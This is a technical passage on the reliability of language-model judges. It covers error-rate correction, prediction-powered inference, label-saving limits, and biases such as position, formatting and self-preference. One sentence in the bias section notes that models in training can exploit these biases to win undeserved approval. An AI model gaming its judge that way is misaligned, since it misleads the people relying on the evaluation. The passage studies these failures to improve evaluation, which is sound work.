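A different approach avoids asking a judge about quality at all. Peer prediction rewards a report according to its statistical relationship with other people's reports on the same subject. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, apply the idea to language models. They show a model two texts, such as two summaries, and ask whether both seem to come from the same source. The score is

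share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs rejected − 1.

This score is Youden's J, applied here to the question of whether two summaries describe the same article. It gives a lower bound on the information that two agents' reports share, measured by total variation distance. A vague summary that would fit any article scores poorly because the model can't match it to another summary of the same article.

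The method works without the source because the other reports contain information about it. If an agent distorts its report after reading the source, the data-processing inequality implies that the distorted report can't share more information with an independent colleague's report than an honest one would. No distortion an agent makes on its own can therefore score higher than honest reporting. The proof doesn't cover agents that coordinate, or that add details merely because others are likely to mention them. The score also tracks quality only when better reports preserve more of the source.

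Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o mini wrote about 30 versions of each text. Its instructions were to be faithful or change only the style for the good-faith versions, and to manipulate the content or make little effort for the problematic ones. The same model then compared the texts in pairs, judging either their quality or whether they shared a source. The table gives the effect size, which is the average score of the good-faith texts minus that of the problematic ones, divided by the standard deviation.

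| Texts | Quality judge without the source | Quality judge with the source | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews of ICLR papers | −1.69 | 0.26 | 1.82 |
| Summaries of news (XSum) | −0.28 | 3.39 | 6.69 |
| Summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | 3.25 | 8.14 | 6.53 |
| Translations of books | −0.62 | 3.50 | 3.08 |

When it didn't have the papers, the quality judge reversed the ranking of the peer reviews and scored the problematic ones higher. Reviews that misdescribed a paper's methods averaged 0.913, slightly above faithful reviews (0.909) and far above the real reviewers' reports (0.383). A judge that can't compare a review with the paper has to rely on features such as detail and fluency, which an inaccurate review can also have.

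The shared-information score got the overall direction right but was a poor guide to individual reviews. Its AUROC for distinguishing a pair of faithful reviews from a pair with one problematic member was 0.544, barely better than chance, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 on the other texts. Low-effort reviews also averaged 0.894, almost as high as faithful ones (0.901) and higher than the real reviewers' reports (0.818). For medical summaries and book translations, a judge that was shown the source separated good texts from bad ones better than the shared-information score did.

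On one set of summaries, the AUROC stayed above 0.70 after superficial changes such as added characters or altered capitalisation. Robertson and Koyejo did not test agents that deliberately maximise their overlap with other reports. Even when agents are honest, if most of them misread a source in the same way, an accurate report overlaps less with the others and may receive a lower score.

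## How many human labels can a judge replace?

A judge's verdicts can't determine a model's accuracy without correct labels, but many developers can afford to have people label a few hundred outputs and can run a judge on thousands more. The judge's value then depends on how much human labelling it saves compared with averaging the human labels alone. The calculations below assume the human labels are correct.

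### Inverting the judge's error rates

If we know the judge's two error rates, we can solve the first section's formula for the pass rate to find the accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. In the running example, it gives (0.84 + 0.4 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.4 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.3 = 80%, which is the true accuracy.

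The denominator is Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. If a developer estimates the true negative rate as 0.35 instead of 0.4, the corrected accuracy falls to 76%, and an estimate of 0.45 raises it to 83%. Errors in the true positive rate change the result more here because most of the answers are correct. Estimating that rate as 0.85 instead of 0.9 gives 96%, and estimating it as 0.95 gives 69%.

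A confidence interval therefore has to include the uncertainty about the error rates. Let a be the corrected accuracy, p the pass rate on n unlabelled answers, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled sample. With TPR and TNR for the two rates, Lee and colleagues use

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀] / J².

More verdicts shrink only the first term. Suppose people label 200 answers from the running example and find 160 correct, and the judge's verdicts are unlimited. The standard error is still 8.2 points, so the 95% interval is about 32 points wide. Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

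If a judge's true positive and true negative rates are equal, inversion can beat the human labels alone only when both rates exceed about 85%, and only for models of middling accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured the rates of seven judges on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None of the judges was good enough for inversion to beat the human labels, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier set, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

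The intervals seem trustworthy when the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. In 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data for each of six models, nominal 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

Developers can narrow the interval somewhat by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label. Lee and colleagues first label a pilot sample of about ten of each, then divide the remaining labels according to the estimated error rates. In the running example, the best division is about 2.4 correct answers for every incorrect one, but it lowers the standard error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points.

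### Prediction-powered inference

The second correction doesn't need separate error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error for a model and removes it:

1. Run the judge on many of the model's outputs and calculate the pass rate.
2. Have people label a random sample of outputs from the same model, and run the judge on those too.
3. On the labelled sample, subtract the pass rate from the share of correct outputs.
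4. Add this difference to the pass rate from the first step.

If the judge passes 84% of all outputs and 84% of the labelled ones, and 80% of the labelled ones are correct, the estimate is 84% + (80% − 84%) = 80%.

This basic version can be worse than having no judge. In the running example, the difference between label and verdict varies more from answer to answer than the label itself does (a variance of 0.198 against 0.160), so basic PPI needs 24% more labels than a plain average. A tuned version avoids the problem by giving the judge less weight. When verdicts are plentiful, we can write it as

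estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.36. Suppose 78% of the labelled answers are correct, and the judge passes 80% of the labelled answers and 84% of all answers. The labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, so the tuned estimate rises from 78% to 78% + 0.36 × (84% − 80%), or about 79.4%.

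The table compares the methods on the running example, assuming unlimited verdicts and a random sample of labelled answers.

| Method | Standard error with 200 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 points | 400 |
| Inversion of error rates | 8.2 points | 3,333 |
| Basic PPI | 3.1 points | 496 |
| Tuned PPI | 2.7 points | 357 |

Inversion does so badly here because it uses the labels only to assess the judge, not to estimate the model's accuracy directly. It does have advantages when the labelled answers come from a different model or contain a different share of correct answers.

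### The correlation between verdicts and labels limits the saving

How much tuned PPI can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the verdict and the correct label when a pass and a correct answer both count as 1. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that

saving ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

A saving of 2 means that 100 labels with the judge are worth 200 without it. The reason for the formula is that a verdict can explain a share ρ² of the variation in the correct labels, and the labels have to average out the rest. For one evaluated model with accuracy a,

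ρ² = J² × a(1 − a) / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)].

In the running example this is 0.09 × 0.16 / (0.84 × 0.16), or about 0.107. The saving is at most a factor of 1.12, so 100 human labels with this judge are worth no more than 112 without it.

Dorner and colleagues show that the same limit applies to PPI and every other unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates average out to the true accuracy over repeated samples, that uses the same random samples of labels and verdicts. Reaching the limit would take an unlimited number of verdicts. With N unlabelled outputs and n labelled ones, the verdicts remove only a share ρ² × N/(N + n) of the variance.

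A judge can replace a large share of human labels only if its verdicts correlate very strongly with them. A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.33, a ρ of 0.8 by a factor of 2.8, and a ρ of about 0.95 by a factor of 10. If the evaluated model is right half the time, a judge would need true positive and true negative rates of about 97% to achieve that tenfold reduction.

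If the labelled answers are a random sample from the model under evaluation, inversion needs (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times as many labels as a plain average, where ρ is the same correlation. It therefore saves labels only when ρ² is above one half.

A judge can agree with human labels at a high rate without correlating strongly with them or reducing the number needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes a random 95% of its answers. The judge agrees with the human labels in 90.5% of cases and its bias is zero, but the correlation is also zero and the judge saves no labels. The developer can't know that the bias is zero without human labels, and in this case estimating the bias takes as much labelling as estimating the accuracy.

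### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge's agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy, then ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The judge's 100 mistakes do the least harm if they are all rejections of correct answers. It then rejects 200 answers, 100 wrong and 100 correct, and every answer it passes is correct.

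Before we see the judge's verdicts, each label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, the 800 passed answers are certain to be correct and have no variance, while the 200 rejected answers each have a 50% chance of being correct and a variance of 0.25. The average variance is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so we need 1.8 times fewer labels for the same precision.

In general, the saving in this best case is a factor of twice the model's accuracy, which approaches two as the model becomes perfect. Dorner and colleagues use calculus to show that no other combination of error rates gives a larger saving. At the opposite extreme, where the judge passes every wrong answer, the saving never exceeds a factor of 1.125.

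The theorem applies to the judge in the running example, because its agreement rate and the model's accuracy are both 80%. The best possible judge with that agreement rate would give a saving of 1.6. This one gives only 1.12 because 12 of its 20 mistakes are wrong answers that it passes.

The theorem extends to judges that are better than the evaluated model. If a judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes can therefore reduce it by at most a factor of four, and a tenfold reduction requires a judge that makes no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model. These are upper limits, and a judge that makes few mistakes can fall well short of them if those mistakes are of the wrong kind.

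### The savings on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues used measured correlations to calculate the largest possible savings for models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures don't show how much current judges could save. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each judge answered the questions itself, and its answers replaced the answer key. The saving stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model to which the theorem didn't apply.

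In this test, the judge answered without seeing the evaluated model's answer, so it could not benefit when checking an answer was easier than producing one. The MT-Bench test is closer to normal judging because GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot responses, with the experts' majority choice as the correct label. The savings factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

A judge can also report a probability instead of a pass or rejection. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used the probability that the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave to the evaluated model's answer. This consistently increased the saving, which slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, a model 5% less accurate than the judge. The saving remained below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-two limit for such graded verdicts, but only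 for PPI, not for every unbiased method.

### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

If a developer skips the correction, a judge weaker than the models it grades can rank them in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the judge marks an answer as correct when it matches the judge's own, it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although A got 85 right and B got 95.

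| Model | Truly correct | Both wrong, so the judge passes the answer | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 15 | 95 |
| B | 95 | 5 | 85 |

A model loses points when it answers a question correctly and the judge gets it wrong, so a better model can score lower than a worse one. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions if each evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. They illustrate it on MMLU by using GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and invented models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers.

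Real models don't improve so neatly, and on questions with more than two options, two wrong answers can differ. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, graded the ten best models on an MMLU leaderboard, it mixed up their order but didn't reverse it.

How badly a judge distorts a ranking depends on its accuracy and on whether its mistakes affect all models equally. In another simulation, Dorner and colleagues used a judge that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random. The ranking was nearly perfect, because random mistakes penalised all models alike. The more accurate Llama judge did worse because its mistakes depended on which model it was grading.

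A high agreement rate can't rule out this kind of distortion. With agreement r, the judge bias can be anywhere from −(1 − r) to +(1 − r), provided the model's accuracy is in a suitable range. The judge could then rank two models in the wrong order if their true scores differ by less than 2(1 − r). Even a judge that agrees with 99% of the correct labels for both models could misrank them if they are less than 2 percentage points apart.

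### Ways around the factor of two

The theorem assumes that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the evaluated model. This assumption often fails when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with the factors of a large number. It also fails when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge, or when they evaluate a cheap model with a much stronger judge. Many deployed models are small to save money, so the last case matters in practice.

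A developer can also draw the labelled sample differently, for example by sampling each subject separately. The judge might outperform the model in some subjects even if it is worse overall. But when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, the saving did not exceed two in any of MMLU's 57 subjects. When those two judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded two in only 6 subjects for Claude and 1 for Llama. These savings are relative to sampling by subject without a judge, which can itself reduce the number of labels needed.

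Another way is to know the judge's error rates in advance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* shows that knowing them exactly removes the 1/(1 − ρ²) limit, because each verdict then gives information about the model's accuracy without further labels. The saving becomes 1 + (N/n) × ρ². In the running example, 10,000 verdicts and 100 labels would be worth about 1,170 labels.

A wrong error rate biases the estimate. If the developer's figure for the true negative rate is 5 points too low or too high, the estimate in this example is off by about 3 points, compared with a standard error of 1.2 points. Collecting more labels and verdicts in the same proportion shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the bias.

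The paper therefore proposes a compromise, which is to estimate the accuracy and both error rates together but restrict each error rate to a range that the labelled data make plausible. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unrestricted methods such as PPI. Splitting the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately raised the improvement to about 30% at best, mainly when labels were scarce. The method reduces noise by allowing a little bias, so the limit for unbiased methods doesn't apply to it. The paper's theoretical analysis covers fixed error rates but not ranges calculated from the same labels used for the estimate.

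### When the labelled answers differ from the rest

Developers often reuse an old labelled set, or build one with many wrong answers to study how the judge fails. The labelled set may then have a different share of correct answers than the set being evaluated.

Suppose only half the labelled answers are correct, but the judge's error rates are the same as in the running example. The judge passes 75% of the labelled answers, so it overstates their accuracy by 25 points. Basic PPI subtracts this from the evaluated model's 84% pass rate and gets 59%, far below the true 80%. Tuned PPI gives an even lower estimate, about 54%, because it stays closer to the share of correct answers in the labelled set. Inversion still gives 80%, since it uses only the two error rates from the labelled set.

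Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They kept the true accuracy of the evaluated answers at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only inversion remained unbiased.

The method assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both sets. A labelled set of obvious mistakes would make the true negative rate look too high, and inversion would carry that error into the result. If the error rates depend on a known feature such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and averaging the results. They also extend the method to scores with more than two levels, using a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers with each true score. Both extensions use the same labels to estimate more error rates, so each estimate is less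 certain.

### When two models share one estimate of the judge's errors

Inversion offers a tempting way to save labels when comparing models. A developer who has labelled an old model's answers could use the resulting error rates for a new model too, and would need no new labels. The estimated difference between models A and B is then simply

(pass rate of A − pass rate of B) / J.

This goes wrong if the judge finds one model easier to assess than the other. Fiedler derives the error that results when model A's accuracy a is calculated with error rates measured on model B:

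bias = [a × (TPR for A − TPR for B) − (1 − a) × (TNR for A − TNR for B)] / J for B.

He tested the shortcut on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's estimated accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge. Shared inversion uses labels for Qwen only. Brackets show 95% intervals.

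| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Inversion, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Tuned PPI, same number of labels as shared inversion | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
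| Tuned PPI, twice the labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Mistral Large had rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, the correction counted nearly all of those extra rejections as real mistakes. Dividing by a J of 0.38 then magnified the error.

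Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size by about 10 points. With a judge this weak, PPI relies mostly on the labelled questions, so an unrepresentative sample may explain the error. Fiedler repeated the test with Gemma 4 31B as the judge and found a similar overestimate, but this is not independent confirmation because both tests divided the questions in the same way.

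PPI doesn't make it safe to share labels between models. When a developer uses one model's labels to correct another's score, the estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, and Fiedler shows that PPI is then identical to inversion. PPI's better results in the table come from labelling both models' answers.

He recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology, the wide gap in J reported in the first section would have been a clear warning. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident false result.

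Comparing J can miss the bias because the bias depends on the two error rates separately. Suppose the judge in the running example has a true positive rate 5 points higher for a second model and a true negative rate 5 points lower. J is 0.3 for both models, but the shared correction overstates the second model's accuracy by 0.05 / 0.3, or about 17 points. In Fiedler's mathematics data, the true positive rates differed by 6 points, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Comparing both rates would therefore have indicated a possible bias that comparing J did not.

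A judge can also estimate the difference between two models accurately while getting both of their scores wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, marked 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's as correct. That gap of 2.5 points is close to the true gap of 2.6, but the models' true accuracies were only 33.4% and 30.8%. The judge overstated both by about 39 points, and these errors happened to almost cancel when one score was subtracted from the other.

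To check whether two models can share error rates, a developer needs labelled answers from both, so sharing saves fewer labels. Fiedler thinks sharing can still save labels overall across many evaluations, once a developer has established that a judge's error rates are stable across a set of models. For a model outside that set, the developer needs labelled answers before sharing error rates with it.

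## What besides correctness changes a verdict?

The methods that use fewer human labels work only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on labelled and unlabelled outputs. But its mistakes can depend on features unrelated to correctness, such as which of two outputs it reads first. To isolate such an effect, researchers change one feature without changing the quality of the outputs, and count how often the verdict changes. Counting wins isn't enough, because if longer answers win more often, the judge may favour length or the longer answers may be better.

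### The order of the two outputs

To isolate the effect of order, Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the pairs from MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far each judge's share of verdicts for one position was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

If position decides the verdict on a share f of the pairs, always in the same direction, the favoured position wins 50% + f/2 of the time. Ignoring ties, position therefore decided the verdict on at least 38% of Qwen 3 8B's pairs. The true share could be higher, because a judge that favoured the first output on some pairs and the second on equally many would show no difference between the two positions' win rates. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias either, because a biased judge can give the same verdict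 each time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95.

The direction of position bias can change with the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model favoured the second position. Order affected its verdict on 329 pairs. It chose the second-placed output both times on 273 of them and the first-placed output both times on 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from balance on MT-Bench, but on the summaries it chose the second-placed output both times on 794 pairs and the first-placed output both times on one. A developer therefore has to test for position bias on the task at hand.

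The order in which a judge sees two outputs matters most when they are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The usual remedy is to judge the pair in both orders. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps a verdict if both orders agree or if one order gives a tie, and records a tie if the two verdicts conflict. Neither output can then win through its position alone. But this doubles the number of judgements, and every pair would be recorded as a tie if the judge always chose the first output. Randomising the order requires no extra judgements and removes the advantage on average, although individual verdicts remain noisy. Developers can also train a judge by rewarding it for reaching the correct verdict in both orders.

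### Length, formatting and tone

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers with repetitive lists to test whether judges would prefer the longer versions. GPT-4 preferred them in 8.7% of cases, and two other judges each did in 91.3%.

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small, because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of length. If the longer answers in a dataset are better on average, a fair judge should show a positive correlation, and a correlation near zero could mean that the judge penalizes length. The values are also surprisingly small, since chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02 in a dataset of this size.

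Adding text that contributes nothing is a better test of length bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added the same harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models, so the better judges were still biased, but less so. One remedy is to estimate the effect of length with a regression and subtract it, though this may also remove credit for useful detail.

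Formatting can strongly affect the verdicts of recent judges. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*) took pairs of answers with the same content and added source titles, citation markers and similar signs of evidence to one of them. A judge unaffected by these additions would have called every pair a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.2%. Source labels alone had a strong effect and extra text of the same length did not, so length doesn't explain the preference.

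Even blank lines in a response can affect a judge's verdict. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed only the line breaks, spacing or indentation of responses. On two of three benchmarks, four judges scored lower on these tests than on any others, including tests with paraphrased responses. The evidence is thin because each benchmark had only ten items. The score also measures agreement with an expected label, so a judge that was wrong both before and after the change counts as unstable.

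*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including sensitivity to assertive wording and emotional tone, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain susceptible to several. Some judges also penalise hedged answers, as the EMBER results showed. Developers, or models in training, can use these biases to win approval their outputs don't deserve.

### The prompt and the score scale

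A verdict can also change when the question to the judge changes. Dev and colleagues found judges less stable when they scored student essays from 1 to 6 than when they answered yes or no about safety violations. The worst result in the paraphrase tests came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the expected score to only 40% of the essays. An exact match is harder on a six-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, and Gemini's essay scores were off by only 0.34 points on average, so it probably missed by a single point in most cases.

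The range of scores a judge can choose from can influence its verdict. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes reducing this effect with contrastive decoding, which chooses each token by comparing the probabilities from two models. Wording can also have an effect. According to the survey on reward modelling, words such as "more" and "less" in a mathematical comparison bias models' answers towards the word used, even when the questions are logically equivalent. A judge asked which answer is worse may therefore not pick the one it would reject when asked which is better.

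*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats any change to the model, the prompt, the scoring instructions or the program that reads the verdict as creating a new judge. This rule is sensible because a measured error rate applies only to the combination that produced it.

### Reluctance to reject

Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted nearly all valid outputs, but also most invalid ones. *Judging the Judges* (2024) describes this leniency with a simple model. The judge gives the correct verdict with probability c. Otherwise, it passes the output with probability q, regardless of quality. This gives

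true positive rate = c + (1 − c) × q

true negative rate = c + (1 − c) × (1 − q).

The two rates sum to 1 + c, so Youden's J equals c. In this model, making the judge stricter trades one kind of error for the other without making its verdicts more informative. The judge in the running example has c = 0.3 and q ≈ 0.86. The paper estimates c = 0.66 and q = 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, and c = 0.87 and q = 0.69 for GPT-4.

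Judges vary in how lenient they are. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 violated the scoring criteria and 16 satisfied them. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 15 of the 16 good records but caught only 11 of the 16 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 12 of the good records and caught 14 of the violations.

One remedy is a minority veto, which rejects an output even if only a few judges on a panel object. Jain and colleagues found that it worked better than a majority vote, but it can't help when nearly every judge misses the fault. They also used a small set of human labels to fit a regression that estimated the share of valid outputs with an error of at most 1.2%, half that of the best panel. Like the statistical corrections in the previous section, the regression corrects the average score but doesn't change individual verdicts.

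### When does a judge favour its own output?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, made self-preference a prominent topic. They found that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more strongly. But people can reasonably disagree about which summary is better, so it was hard to tell how much of this preference was deserved.

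Chen and colleagues used questions with known correct answers to separate legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions that exactly one of them got right. The judge's answer is right on 80 questions, and it chooses its own answer on 78 of those. Its answer is wrong on the other 20, and it still chooses its own answer on 14. The judge favours itself 92 times in total, and 78 of those choices, or 85%, are legitimate. But when its own answer is wrong, it chooses that answer 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this second rate the harmful self-preference propensity.

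One study had 11 open models judge their own answers against those of seven other models in mathematics, general knowledge and coding. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, and they favoured their own answers more. In mathematics pairs with one right and one wrong answer, when Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But it also chose its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was seldom the wrong one.

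Correct labels therefore show whether a judge's preference for its own answer is deserved, but they don't show that it favours a wrong answer because it wrote that answer. The judge might accept the same mistake in an answer written by another model or a person.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They first measured the probability that a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability again. They counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference. The table shows six of their results.

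| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
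| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. But that is an average over large differences, and some of the bigger models still showed clear excess self-preference. Qwen's figure for mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers. For open-ended tasks, the labels came from other language models, which have their own biases.

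The other model may have made a different mistake that was easier to spot, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were consistent, though less precise.

The control changes the explanation for a judge's self-favoring verdicts more than their effect on a leaderboard. Suppose a judge accepts any wrong answer to a question that it got wrong itself. Even with no preference for its own text, it would raise its own score the most, because it got all of those questions wrong while other models got only some of them wrong.

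The usual remedy for self-preference is to have the judge reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, and that models trained for long reasoning chose them even less often. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, including for Qwen models. Reasoning may help a judge reject wrong answers in general without removing the extra credit it gives its own answers.

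### Related models and similar errors

Developers can avoid self-preference by not letting a model judge its own outputs, but the judge may still favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts for output quality and finds that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Similar errors, as well as a shared developer, can affect a judge's verdict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' errors are, and reported that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. Shared misconceptions can produce this effect even if the judge doesn't recognise the other model's style.

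Familiar wording is another possible cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer text with low perplexity, to which the judge model assigns high probability. A judge with this preference would favour its own writing most and similar writing to a lesser degree.

Newer judges don't always favour models from their own family. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations produced with four models, including themselves. Comparing the gap between GPT's and Gemini's scores under each judge cancels out general leniency. On one measure, Gemini led GPT by 12 points under the GPT judge and by 23 under the Gemini judge, as self-preference would predict. On another, Gemini's lead was 12 points under the GPT judge and 9 under its own, a slight difference in the opposite direction.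 The study used the lower of the two scores for each explanation, so that neither judge could raise a result by itself.

### Does a newer or larger judge solve the problem?

In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit of two ways to upgrade a judge, switching to a larger model or to a newer release. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They tested the judges on LLMBar, two other sets of answer pairs (PandaLM and Chatbot Arena), and a set of technical answers with three grades.

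Only one upgrade produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and produced a smaller improvement on Chatbot Arena. No step between neighbouring MiniMax releases changed accuracy on the sets of pairs by more than 2.2 points. Other upgrades may still have had small effects that add up, but from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy on PandaLM went from 77.9% to 76.9%, and exact agreement on the technical answers fell from 59.5% to 53.0%. A different judge came first on each of the three sets of pairs.

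Biases were smaller in the stronger judges but still present. On LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. The latest MiniMax model, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts, with a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and the share changed. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a judge that reverses its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders.

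A weak judge scored much higher after debating with a strong one, but the gain may have come entirely from the strong judge. Qwen3 4B reached 89.7% after debating with GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0% without debate.

### Identical and nearly identical outputs

Two copies of the same answer can't differ in quality, so any preference between them is an error. Zheng and colleagues gave judges such pairs in 2023, and the judges always declared a tie. Usami and colleagues repeated the test with 102 answers from RewardBench 2, two judges and two prompts, and found no false preferences in any of the four combinations. With 102 cases, the true rate of false preferences could still be as high as 2.9%.

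Unusual inputs can cause an otherwise reliable judge to fail. In a smaller study by the same researchers, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical text but picked one answer over the other in all 80 trials where both answers were empty or blank.

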